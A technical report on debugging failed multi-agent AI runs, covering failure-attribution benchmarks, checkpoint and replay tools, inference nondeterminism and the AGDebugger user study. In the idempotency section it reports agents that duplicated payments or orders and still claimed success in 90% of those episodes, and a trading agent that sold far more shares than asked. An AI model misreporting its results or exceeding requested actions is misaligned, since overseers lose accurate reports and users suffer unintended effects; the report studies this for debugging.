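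In the other 530 failures, the right actions would still have worked at every point in the run. These runs therefore have no decisive step in the sense of a point of no return, which is stricter than the Who&When definition. A developer with a run like this should probably suspect the decision to give up and whatever led to it.

The 11% comes from one small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it is not a general figure for AI agents either. The same kind of check found a point of no return in 87% of GPT-4.1's failures on a telecom support task and in 8% of a coding agent's failures. The coding figure rises to 52% if the check covers only whether the correct patch can still be applied, not whether the repaired program passes its tests.

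A low or negative gain also doesn't prove that a diagnoser ignores the content. On the longer runs in one airline set, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently because it was looking for an early cause while the labels marked the end of the run. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral Small that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Both improved scores were still below the last-step rule's accuracy.

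Position matters less on Who&When, but enough to change how the early results look:

| | Magentic-One | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Best of first, middle and last | 12.1% (last) | 15.9% (first) |
| Best single step number | 13.4% | 26.0% |
| Best original method, 2025 | 8.6% | 25.4% |
| RAFFLES | 27.6% | 51.6% |

The best original method did worse than always naming the last step on Magentic-One, and slightly worse than always naming the second step on the generated teams. RAFFLES, a later system that repeatedly proposes a culprit and evaluates the proposal, and several other published methods clearly beat every position-only rule. EMFA's scores exceed those in the second row by about 21 points on Magentic-One and 34 on the generated teams, so the progress since the original paper is mostly real. The 34-point gain falls to 24 when measured against the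 second-step rule.

### Marks left by injected errors

Because labelling natural failures is slow, some newer collections use artificial ones. Their builders insert an error at a known step and let the run continue, so nobody has to label the failure afterwards. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, was built this way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) checked whether the insertion leaves a mark that a diagnoser could find without understanding the mistake.

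In one of the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro, an agent that plays a text game, inserting an error leaves an obvious clue to its location. In 310 of 311 traces, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, and the steps produced afterwards have none. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time by reading the traces without this shortcut.

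Inserted errors have other giveaways besides missing reasoning. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step at a time, so it couldn't compare steps. It found the error in all 311 of these traces and in 95% of 3,276 traces from a second system, where the reasoning usually continues to the end. The inserted errors may contain signs of the instruction that produced them, or they may just state the mistake unusually plainly. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

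This matters most for trained locators. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the labels from the text game, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most nine. The trained models had evidently learned to find where the reasoning stops, and the reasoning in a developer's own failed runs won't stop there.

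A third collection, AFTraj, contains both inserted errors and failures that agents produced on their own, so results on the two can be compared directly. A word-frequency classifier that saw one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. The classifier led by 66% to 48% on the inserted errors, but GPT-4.1 led by 55% to 20% on the natural failures. The two groups also contain different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap. But a developer debugging a real team of agents has only natural failures, so a locator's score on inserted errors is a poor reason to choose it. A better test is to label a few dozen of that team's failures and check whether the locator is more accurate than always naming the last step.

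## Restoring a run to an earlier point and continuing it

A developer who wants to test a suspected step can return the agents to the point just before it by loading a checkpoint. Alternatively, the developer can restart the system from the beginning and supply the recorded result of each model or tool call until the system reaches that step. Neither method undoes the original run's effects on the outside world, and the models may behave differently after the chosen step than they did in the original run.

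### Loading a checkpoint

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, represents a team of agents as a graph. Each node is a piece of code, such as one agent's turn, and the nodes read and update a shared state. The graph runs in rounds called super-steps, and the framework saves a checkpoint at the end of each one, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. The checkpoint contains the values in the shared state, the names of the nodes due to run next, the super-step number and a link to the previous checkpoint.

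LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two uses for a checkpoint. A replay continues from it unchanged, while a fork edits the state first. Suppose the Yankees team were a LangGraph system that kept the current instruction in its own field. The code might look like this:

```python
history = list(graph.get_state_history(config))
before = next(s for s in history
              if s.metadata["step"] == 30 and s.next == ("web_surfer",))

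# Replay: the same state, but new model and tool calls
graph.invoke(None, before.config)

# Fork: change the instruction, then continue
fork = graph.update_state(before.config, values={
    "instruction": "Sort the batting table by walks, then read the top row."})
graph.invoke(None, fork)
```

Nodes before the checkpoint don't run again, because their results are already in the saved state. Everything after it runs again, including model calls and requests to outside services. If the system pauses for human input, it will pause again, so a developer comparing two continuations has to give the same answer in both. A fork starts a new branch and leaves the original history intact, so the developer can try several edits from one checkpoint.

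LangGraph applies an edit the same way it applies a node's output. If the instruction were in a message list that appends each update, the edit would add the clear instruction after the vague one, and the WebSurfer would read both. A graph inside another graph counts as a single super-step by default, so the developer can't return to a point in the middle of it without turning on separate checkpoints for the inner graph. A fast mode called "exit" saves state only when the run ends or pauses, so a team that ran in this mode has no intermediate checkpoints to load.

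Microsoft Agent Framework also saves a checkpoint after every superstep. According to Microsoft, each checkpoint holds the state of every component, the messages due for delivery in the next superstep, pending requests and responses, and any shared state. The undelivered messages matter for debugging because they would include an instruction that the Orchestrator had sent and the WebSurfer hadn't yet read. The developer can restore the checkpoint in the same run or load it into a new copy of the system.

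The framework can save and restore a custom component's internal state only if the developer has written code to do both. A custom WebSurfer that kept its history in an ordinary variable and had no such code would start with an empty history after a restore, and might act differently for that reason alone. AGDebugger, the tool from the Yankees study, also depends on saved agent states.

### Feeding back recorded results

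Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe SymTrace, a tool that rebuilds the earlier part of a run instead of loading it. During the original run, hooks in the agent framework save every model and tool call with its full input and result. SymTrace then combines these boundary records with everything else it needs for a restart:

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

T is the task, s₀ the starting state, c the configuration and R the list of boundary records. G is a graph showing which events depended on which, and O is the order in which they happened. SymTrace needs both because the graph may allow more than one order. For example, if two searches depend only on the plan, either could have come first.

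The replay works as follows:

1. SymTrace restarts the system with the same task, starting state and configuration.
2. When the system is about to call a model or a tool, SymTrace intercepts the request and compares it with the next record. Both the position in the order and the content must match.
3. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded result without making the call. The system's own code processes this result and moves on to its next request. SymTrace also compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the content, to confirm that the rebuilt event is the same as the original.
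4. If they don't match, SymTrace stops and reports the first difference. It doesn't look further down the list for a record that fits.
5. At the target step, SymTrace sends the request to the live model, with repair advice added if the developer has supplied any. All later calls are live too.

The strict matching prevents the system from receiving a recorded answer to a different question. If the restarted Orchestrator asked for a different player's at bats and got the recorded reply about Jackson, the developer would be continuing from an exchange that never took place.

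Unlike restoring a checkpoint, rerunning the system's code on the recorded replies recreates state that nobody thought to save. Magentic-One's stall counter, for instance, would go up at the same points as before, because the code would process the same replies. Replaying the prefix also requires no model calls.

This method has stricter requirements, however. The code and configuration must be the same as in the original run, and the code must always respond the same way to the same inputs. The record must also include every outside input that affects the run. For example, if the program put the current time into a prompt and the comparison didn't ignore it, the request wouldn't match the recorded one and the replay would stop.

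*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the developer choose which calls run live and which return recorded results, so a live call can come between two recorded ones. This is useful for testing a change to a tool's code. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks for a trade of about $1,000 and the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle supplies the agent's recorded decision and runs the new version of the trading tool live, so the developer can see whether the tool now blocks the order.

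Chronicle's check is looser than SymTrace's. Chronicle returns recorded results in order for each model or tool, so the third call gets the third result, and it raises an error if the number of calls changes. It can miss a change in the order of calls if each model or tool is still called the same number of times. Chawla and Koul tested it on six small incidents with simulated models. This shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence about long runs with a real provider.

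### What neither method can restore

Replaying recorded results doesn't put the browser back on the right page, which matters once the run goes live again. If SymTrace returned stored screenshots for the first thirty steps of the Yankees run, the real browser would never have opened the batting table, and the next live step would scroll a blank window. The developer would have to open the page before resuming the run live.

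Even that may not be enough, because the remote site may have changed its content or layout, or may block the request. Some of the browser's state, such as a login session or a half-completed form, can also depend on the site's server. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *AgentRewind*, a system that lets agents return to earlier checkpoints during a run. AgentRewind restores the agent's context and the files in its workspace, including files it changed or deleted. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to other programs' running state.

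Actions that affect outside systems, such as emails and payments, raise two problems. If the agent created a customer record before the target step and the developer has since reset the database, replaying the stored "success" message won't bring the record back, and later steps that need it will fail. If the developer hasn't reset anything, the effects of steps after the target remain. Suppose the original run placed an order at step 40 and the developer restores it to step 31. The restored agent has no record of the order, so it may place another each time the developer continues the run from that point.

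Clocks can break a replay in less obvious ways. Chawla and Koul warn that recorded results are faithful only if a call depends solely on its recorded input, which isn't true if the code also reads a clock or a database. File timestamps change when a program recreates the files, so *ControlScope* (2026), a study of when agents should revise their plans, standardizes timestamps before comparing files but keeps the modification times that matter to the task.

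### Sandboxes, mocks and protection against duplicates

The safest remedy is to run the agents in an environment that the developer can reset. *ControlScope* repeats the recorded actions in an isolated workspace to rebuild the run up to the restore point, then compares the calls, results and files with those of the original run. This puts the environment in the right state, which feeding back stored results does not do.

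AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with databases behind them, allows something similar. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) used it to re-execute 200 sampled episodes from the agents' recorded code, and all 200 ran. In a later re-execution, they also required the database, the sequence of calls and the error to match the earlier records, and only 179 of the 200 passed. A developer should check a restored environment before relying on it, even if it is supposed to replay exactly.

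A mocked tool returns prepared results instead of contacting a real service. Shah's causal replay tool uses mocks in its demonstrations and leaves real side effects out of scope. Mocks work well until an edit makes the agent do something new. A mock built from the original Yankees run would have results for scrolling down the table, but none for clicking the column heading to sort it, which the improved instruction requires. If the mock returned the old unsorted page, a good edit would look like a failure. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends an explicit rule for calls that have no recorded result. For instance, the mock could stop the run or pass the call to a live copy of the site.

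When the team has to use a real service, the developer needs protection against repeated actions. A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request. If the service receives two requests with the same key, it acts once and returns the first result again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in a simulation of six services, with faults such as timeouts. When every action that changed something accepted a key, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Without keys, an agent can check whether an action has already happened before repeating it, but this fails if the first request is still on its way. For example, the agent finds no charge, sends a second request, and then both go through. Leading models created duplicates in 56% of such episodes. Agents reported success in their final messages in 90% of the episodes with duplicates, so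 those messages were little help in finding the problem.

Checking can also make a debugging replay misleading. An agent restored to step 31 might look at the order list, find the order from the original run and conclude that its work is done. The continuation would then succeed for a reason unrelated to the edit.

Keys are also less reliable if the model makes them up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that an agent usually writes slightly different requests after a restore, so the service treats them as new ones. Trofimov and Novikov saw this in a pilot with 17 episodes, in which an agent rewrote its code after the code had failed partway through. Asking the model to supply keys didn't noticeably reduce the harm, because it gave the same operation a new key. In Li's results, too, every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had left out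 the key on its first attempt or changed it on the retry. An agent restored to a checkpoint is even less likely to reuse a key it created after that checkpoint.

The surrounding program could instead derive the key from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that content-based keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 recoveries that caused harm, mostly in a simulated shop. But in 30 episodes the keys would also have matched actions that the task required, for instance when an agent emptied a cart and had to add the same product again. For debugging, where the developer may want many continuations from one point, a sandbox is usually a much better choice than keys.

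### Agents that act at the same time

Restoring a run is harder if agents work in parallel. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework save a checkpoint only after every component in a superstep has finished. If three agents search different websites at once and the second makes a mistake, the developer can return to the point before all three started, but not to the point when only the first had finished. All three searches then run again, and the other two may also return different results. LangGraph also saves each node's output when the node finishes, so that a crash doesn't waste completed work, but LangChain notes that these partial saves aren't checkpoints a developer can return to.

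When a replay uses recorded results, keeping requests in order is difficult. SymTrace matches requests by their observed order but doesn't control the system's scheduler. If two agents' requests arrive in the opposite order on replay, the strict check should stop the replay, even if the order didn't affect the outcome. Chronicle doesn't capture parallel tool calls.

Even if the earlier steps are restored correctly, the later ones may also run in a different order than before. If two agents write to the same file after the restore, the result may depend on which one finishes first. Magentic-One mostly avoids these problems because its agents take turns.

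### Why the model may answer differently

Hosted models' outputs for the same input vary even at temperature zero, where the models always pick the most likely next token, because of the rounding differences that Shah mentions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how these differences arise.

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

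A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the programs that run on its graphics chips divide up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore have its numbers added in a different order at a busy moment than at a quiet one. This changes the results only slightly, but if two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token is then based on different text.

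A server that receives exactly the same batch of requests normally gives exactly the same results, but a user can't control which other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab therefore found that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation for varying results, isn't the main cause.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent run, a similarly small difference might send the WebSurfer to another page. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive because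 small early differences can lead to a different chain of thought.

The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions doesn't depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new version was slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short responses, even after some optimization. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse case, in which one request that needed deterministic output cut the speed of the entire batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding the work to a repeatable size instead, which lets the server keep using more of its fast code.

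vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have deterministic modes, but these don't work in every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, down to the last bit. They tested four deterministic configurations of the two programs. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches on every kind of test.

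One of those tests compared scores computed with and without saved calculations. Servers often save the calculations for a conversation's earlier text so that they don't have to repeat them at each step. If a developer replays the run the next day, the server has probably discarded them and must process the whole history again. In vLLM's default mode, the scores matched in only three of 14 comparisons. A mismatch doesn't always change the chosen token, but over a long continuation there are many chances for it to do so.

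Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved formally that, under certain assumptions about the hardware and compiler, its output doesn't depend on batching or saved calculations. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. Developers who run their own models can use these methods to make a replay repeatable, but those who use a hosted model depend on the provider. In either case, measuring how often the replayed actions match the original ones, as Shah's tool does, is a sensible precaution.

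### How often the same failure comes back

Luan and colleagues tested how much restoring the prefix helps reproduce a failure. They ran three agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. Human annotators marked the earliest point in each run with an actionable error that led to the failure. The researchers then reran each failed run three times in full and replayed it three times with SymTrace from the marked point, with no repair advice. A language model judged whether the same failure had occurred again, based on the type of error, how it happened and its role in the run.

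| The same failure occurred | Full rerun | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| In all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

The prefixes were exact in all 1,608 replays, and all 6,159 reused events matched their original hashes. So the remaining 19% of replays differed because of something at or after the marked point, or because the judge was wrong.

This is partly because the replay generates the marked step again, so the model may avoid its original mistake or make a different one. In one AG2 task, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers, with no tool calls in between. All the requests used temperature zero, but they went to a hosted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Luan and colleagues couldn't confirm which company was running it or which version they got. A no-change replay keeps the original action at that step, so it should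 reproduce the failure more often than this test did.

In another task, the original run got a normal response from Wikipedia, but the replay got an error for sending too many requests. Luan and colleagues didn't exclude tasks that depended on outside state, and 70 of the 200 tasks involved changing something on a website. An exact prefix doesn't show that those websites were back in their original state.

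The judge's errors explain less. People checked 72 judgments and found five clear mistakes and three uncertain cases, which together came to at most about 7% of all judgments after weighting. In all five clear mistakes, the judge missed a failure that had recurred, so the true rates are probably slightly higher than those in the table.

Replay helped most when there was more history to preserve. The published percentages imply the following group sizes:

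| Events reused | Failures | Gain over full rerun, per attempt | Gain, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 381 | 9.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 4–8 | 107 | 17.8 points | 18.7 points |
| 9 or more | 48 | 25.7 points | 27.1 points |

In a full rerun, the team can take a different route at any step before the error, so it may never reach the situation in which the error occurred. A replay prevents this by holding those steps fixed. In 71% of the failures, the error came after only two or three events, so there was little to hold fixed. Replay may therefore help long runs like the Yankees one by more than the overall gain of about 13 points. But the groups weren't random, and late failures may differ from early ones in other ways, so prefix length may not account for the whole trend.

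One replay isn't enough, because a failure that doesn't recur in the first will often recur in the second or third. Only 281 of the 536 failures recurred in all three replays, but at least 509 (95%) recurred in at least one, as calculated from the two rates.

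## Editing messages by hand: AGDebugger and what its users did

AGDebugger is a graphical tool that lets users return a team of agents to an earlier message, edit that message and have the team continue from there. Epperson and colleagues designed it after interviewing five developers, then watched 14 people use it on failed runs. Participants liked being able to go back and edit, but only two of the eight who tried to steer a failed run to the right answer succeeded.

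### Three complaints from developers

All five developers worked at Microsoft. Two were core contributors to AutoGen, the framework Magentic-One is built on, and the other three had built prototypes with AutoGen.

They found long conversations hard to read. They usually printed every message to the console, saved the output as one text file and read through it afterwards. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more, and some messages, such as the output of a script an agent had written, were hard to interpret even on their own.

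They also had no good way to intervene in a run. Two of them wanted breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen place so that the developer can inspect it. In a typical failure, the agents made a reasonable plan, carried out the first few steps correctly and then got stuck on one step, and everything after it went wrong. The developers wanted to go back to the last point where the agents were making progress and try again from there.

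Four of the five complained about how long it took to test a change to the team of agents. After rewriting an agent's standing instructions or giving it a different tool, they had to restart the task and wait for the run to reach the problem again. They wanted to freeze the conversation at the critical point and try several fixes from there.

### A session on the Yankees run

To start, the developer writes a short Python file that creates the team and opens AGDebugger with it, according to the project page, Microsoft's *AGDebugger* (2025). A session on the Yankees question could then go like this:

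1. **Pause.** Messages between agents wait in a queue, and a play button delivers them one after another. When the WebSurfer reports the wrong player, the developer pauses the queue.
2. **Step.** The developer can now deliver one message at a time and read what each agent does with it, including its logged "thoughts". They can also write a new message to one agent or to the whole team.
3. **Choose a message.** Scrolling back, the developer finds the instruction in which the Orchestrator asked for the player with the most walks and his at bats.
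4. **Edit it.** The developer rewrites the instruction so that it tells the WebSurfer to sort the batting table by walks, from highest to lowest, and give the at bats in the first row. One participant in the study made this edit.
5. **Fork.** When the developer saves the edit, AGDebugger loads the checkpoint from just before the team processed that message and opens a new session. The two sessions share the earlier messages, and the original continuation stays available.
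6. **Continue.** The edited message goes back into the queue, and the WebSurfer receives it as an ordinary instruction from the Orchestrator. Everything from there on is live.
7. **Compare.** An overview draws each session as a column of small rectangles, one per message, with a dash where the fork begins. The user can color the rectangles by sender, recipient or message type. On benchmark tasks, a tick or cross marks whether the session reached the right answer.

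The columns line up at the fork, so the developer can quickly see, for example, that the edited session called the Coder where the original kept scrolling. To find out whether the WebSurfer read the right row, the developer still has to open the messages.

A reset button does the same thing without an edit, giving a no-change replay. Epperson and colleagues describe it as a way to see what happens on a retry, but they counted only participants' edits, so it isn't clear how often anyone used the button as a control.

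The developer should also check the other agents' saved histories. The Orchestrator wrote its instruction before AGDebugger took the checkpoint, so its history may still contain the original wording. In that case, the WebSurfer would act on the edited instruction while the Orchestrator assessed progress against the original.

### "Good enough" checkpoints

AGDebugger saves every agent's state before the team processes each new message. As with custom components in Microsoft Agent Framework, the agent's developer has to supply the code: `save_state` returns whatever the agent will need later, and `load_state` puts it back. For an agent that only executes code and remembers nothing, both can be almost empty. A simplified version for the WebSurfer might look like this:

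```python
async def save_state(self):
    return {"history": list(self.history),
            "url": self.page.url,
            "scroll": await self.page.evaluate("window.scrollY")}

async def load_state(self, state):
    self.history = list(state["history"])
    await self.page.goto(state["url"])
    await self.page.evaluate("y => window.scrollTo(0, y)", state["scroll"])
```

This saves the address and the scroll position but not the state of any scripts running on the page. Epperson and colleagues decided that capturing more wasn't worth the effort. Under what they call a "good enough" policy, a reset puts the agents close to where they were, and they look at their situation again before continuing. Whoever writes the two functions decides how closely a reset restores the earlier state.

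This policy is sensible for exploring, but it can mislead. Suppose the WebSurfer had already sorted the table by clicking a column heading, and the site sorted it in the browser without changing the address. After a reset, the page would load with the table in its default order. The continuation might then fail because the table was unsorted, even if the edit was good. Comparing the continuation with a no-change replay from the same checkpoint would help, because both would start from the same unsorted table.

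### Six people looking for errors

In the first part of the study, six people from Microsoft read the logs of two failed Magentic-One runs and described what had gone wrong. Four were graduate students and two were research scientists, and most had experience developing agents. In one run, the agents were trying to answer the Yankees question. In the other, they had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east (the answer is Braintree and Honolulu). The log of that second run had 90 messages.

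Each person had 15 minutes per run. They used the full version of AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version for the other, which showed the messages but had no resets or overview.

With the full version, participants read for about 10 of the 15 minutes before trying an edit. All six edited at least one message, although the task was only to identify errors and propose fixes. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because it let them edit messages and reset.

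However, Epperson and colleagues report that participants described the errors equally well with both versions, so the study provides no evidence that editing improves diagnosis. The test was weak, since people who had read for 10 minutes had only about five left to learn from their edits, and each person diagnosed just one run with each version.

### Eight people trying to fix the run

The second part involved three research scientists and five graduate students from the same company, all new to the study. Two of the eight had never developed an agent, and two had done so extensively. Each spent 30 minutes on one of the two failed runs, trying to steer the agents to the correct answer. They received a summary of the errors the first six participants had found, to save reading time.

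Participants rated going back and editing 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. There were eight ratings, so seven people gave it a 5 and one gave it a 4. Sending new messages and the overview each averaged 4.1. AGDebugger also lets users change an agent's configuration, including its standing instructions and model, but nobody did. Participants seemed worried about breaking an agent whose code they didn't know well.

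The eight people made 24 edits in total, and some made five each. Epperson and colleagues sorted the edits into three kinds:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the Yankees task |
|---|---|---|
| Add more specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks and give the at bats in the first row |
| Simplify the instructions | 5 | Ask only who had the most walks, and leave out the at bats |
| Modify the plan | 5 | Suggest that a Python library might have old baseball statistics |

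Each kind of edit tests a different guess about the failure. Adding detail tests whether the instruction was too vague, simplifying tests whether it required too much at once, and modifying the plan tests whether the whole approach was wrong. If the more detailed instruction works, the developer has a reason to improve how the Orchestrator writes instructions before changing the WebSurfer.

One of the two successful participants changed the plan so that the team used code instead of searching the web. The other told the agents to sort a table before returning results. The paper classifies the sorting instruction as a simplification, although its example of adding detail is also an instruction to sort the table. The boundary between the categories is evidently unclear, and two successes are far too few to show which kind of edit works best.

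Both successful edits came near the beginning of the conversation. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model also receives a long history, which may influence it more than the edited message does. That is plausible, but an early edit also makes the agents redo more of the run, which gives them more chances to avoid the original mistake for reasons unrelated to the edit. For instance, the Python suggestion in the table was added to the user's question itself, so continuing from there is practically a full rerun with a hint.

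Some edits failed because they didn't suit the agent that received them. The WebSurfer handles one task per instruction, but several participants gave it reasonable requests that involved more, such as visiting three websites and gathering information before replying. The interface didn't warn them, because an agent accepts any text, whereas an ordinary program would usually reject input of the wrong type.

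In other cases, participants couldn't tell whether an edit had done anything. An edit's effect might not show until several messages later, and by then the new conversation could differ from the old one just because of randomness in the model's output. After several rounds of this, one participant resorted to capital letters to tell the agents not to summarize the whole page and to return only the list of cities.

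### How far the study goes

The study is good evidence that developers want to go back and edit messages. The interviewees asked for this without having seen the tool, and nearly everyone who tried the tool rated it highly. All the participants worked at Microsoft, though, and some of AGDebugger's creators also built Magentic-One, so the ratings may be a little high.

There is much less evidence that editing by hand repairs runs. Everyone in the second part had the full tool, so there is no comparison group. There were only two tasks, and Magentic-One had consistently failed both, which makes it less likely that the two correct answers were pure luck. But the study doesn't report how often the agents would have succeeded from the same messages without an edit, or how often the two successful edits would have worked again. Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that a changed outcome may be due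 to luck and recommend running the same edit several times, but the eight participants had only 30 minutes each, which left little time for that.

The study also ended before any participant made a lasting fix. Editing a message fixes one conversation, but the Orchestrator may write the same vague instruction the next time the team runs. A lasting fix would change the Orchestrator's own instructions or code and work on other tasks too. The researchers say longer studies are needed to see how developers would use the tool while building a team of agents.

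### Whether AGDebugger is still maintained

AGDebugger is open source but no longer seems to be under active development. An October 2025 listing of the repository shows seven open issues and a last change on September 13 of that year.

AGDebugger also depends on AutoGen, a framework for which Microsoft has named a successor, Agent Framework. When Microsoft introduced the successor, it said AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. By August 2026, Microsoft's project page, *AutoGen*, described the framework as community managed and directed new users to Agent Framework. AGDebugger requires an AutoGen team, so a developer who has moved to the new framework would have to adapt AGDebugger or do without it.

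An editing interface is a fairly small addition to a framework that already has checkpoints. Ma and colleagues built a minimal one for a team of agents that solves math problems in AG2, another agent framework. On a web page, the user picks an agent and a step, edits the message or plan, and replays the run from the saved state.

### Later tools and their user studies

Later user studies have mostly measured how well people read a trace, the activity that took up most of the time in AGDebugger's first experiment. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers diagnose failed Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions, once with plain logs and once with summaries at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations.

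The other tools in this group are mainly for single agents. AgentStepper adds breakpoints to coding agents and lets the user edit prompts, model responses, tool calls and tool results. Hutter and Pradel (2026, *AgentStepper*) tested it on 12 students and doctoral candidates. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026, *AgentGUI*) and Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026, *From Watching to Steering*) timed people as they answered questions about recorded runs. VibeTrace, the system in the second paper, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram.

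| Study | People | Measure | Ordinary logs or viewer | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 12 | Failures reported per run | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Hutter and Pradel | 12 | Bugs correctly identified | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Time per question | 145 s | 90 s |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Correct answers | 76% | 95% |

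The two sets of question-answering results suggest fairly clearly that a good display helps people find things in a trace. The diagnosis results are less certain because there was no answer key for the failures that Sheng's participants reported, so some of the extra ones may not have been real. Participants also agreed with each other more when they used DiLLS. With it, 58% of the failures were found by all three people who examined the case, compared with 20% using plain logs. But DiLLS marks plans, actions and operations as failed or successful, so people may have agreed because it pointed them to the same places. Their confidence also rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but this is an improvement only if their diagnoses were right.

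Hutter and Pradel did know the correct answers, because the failures came from known bugs in the code around the model. In one case, a tool reported success but never applied the agent's change to the file. AgentStepper shows file changes after every tool call, so users could see that the file hadn't changed. On each bug, three of the five people using AgentStepper answered correctly, compared with one of the six without it. The paper describes the advantage on both bugs as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, a standard check for samples this small, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each. On general questions about a run, the two groups scored almost the same, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% without. Everyone worked from finished runs, so the study didn't test live editing.

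Only a few studies have had people change something and run the agents again. In *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025), eight people tried to improve deliberately flawed teams of agents that designed a web page or wrote part of an academic paper. They edited the agents' configuration, which AGDebugger's users had avoided, and reran the workflow. Changing the configuration is closer to a lasting fix than editing one message. A language model judged each agent's output, and participants sometimes pasted its criticism into their revised prompts. They preferred XAGEN to raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool, but the study reports only their ratings, not whether the revised teams did better. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, too short to refine a workflow fully.

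VibeTrace has the closest equivalent to AGDebugger's fork. One of eight experienced users asked a coding agent for a small app that suggests meals, and disliked the colors and visual style it chose. He went back to the point just before the agent started building, kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design with him first. The agent asked him several questions, and he preferred the new version. This is a realistic use of forking, but it is a single case, and the problem with the original run was more a mismatch with his taste than a failure. Yan and colleagues didn't compare forking with starting again. Zhao and colleagues, whose tool also lets a person redirect a running agent, say that experiments with live human steering are still to be done.

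Comparing runs was the step that left AGDebugger's users unsure whether their edits had worked, and two other tools from 2026 are designed for this. *InconLens* (2026) helps developers compare repeated runs of the same team and see how differences in coordination led to different outcomes. *AgentCheck* (2026) records a run, replays it with exactly one tool response changed, and marks where the two runs diverge. It tests how an agent copes with a faulty tool, so it starts with a good run and introduces a fault, but a developer could use the same side-by-side view to see how a correction changes a failed run.

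## Choosing an edit that tests one explanation

Participants who steered runs in the AGDebugger study edited messages to get the right answer. An edit like that can succeed without showing why the original run failed. To test an explanation, the developer has to decide before the replay which result would count against it, then choose an edit that could produce that result.

### From a suspicion to a prediction

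The claim "The Orchestrator's instruction caused the failure" is too vague to test without a specific step, change and expected difference. A testable version is that if the instruction had told the WebSurfer to sort the table, with everything before it unchanged, the team would reach 519 more often than it does from the same point with the original instruction. If the WebSurfer sorts the table and the team does no better, the explanation is probably wrong.

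Ma and colleagues describe a test in which Magentic-One had to find when the Tri-Rail train with the most passengers on a certain day was due at Pompano Beach. The diagnoser, a language model, attributed the failure to the WebSurfer not finding a data file, so the edited instruction told the WebSurfer to open that file. It did, but the team still failed, and Ma and colleagues count the explanation as refuted. However, the WebSurfer had already opened the file in the original run, so the edit changed almost nothing. A closer look at the trace would have been enough to reject the explanation.

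If a replay still fails after an edit, that is evidence only that the edit wasn't enough to fix the run. Suppose a run contains two separate mistakes, each of which would spoil the answer. Correcting one leaves the other, so the replay fails even though the developer has found a real mistake.

An edit that rescues a run doesn't necessarily show where the mistake began. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark that scores models on diagnosing failed runs, gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can rescue the run. A developer who tests only step 40 learns that the run could still be saved there, but may never look at step 5.

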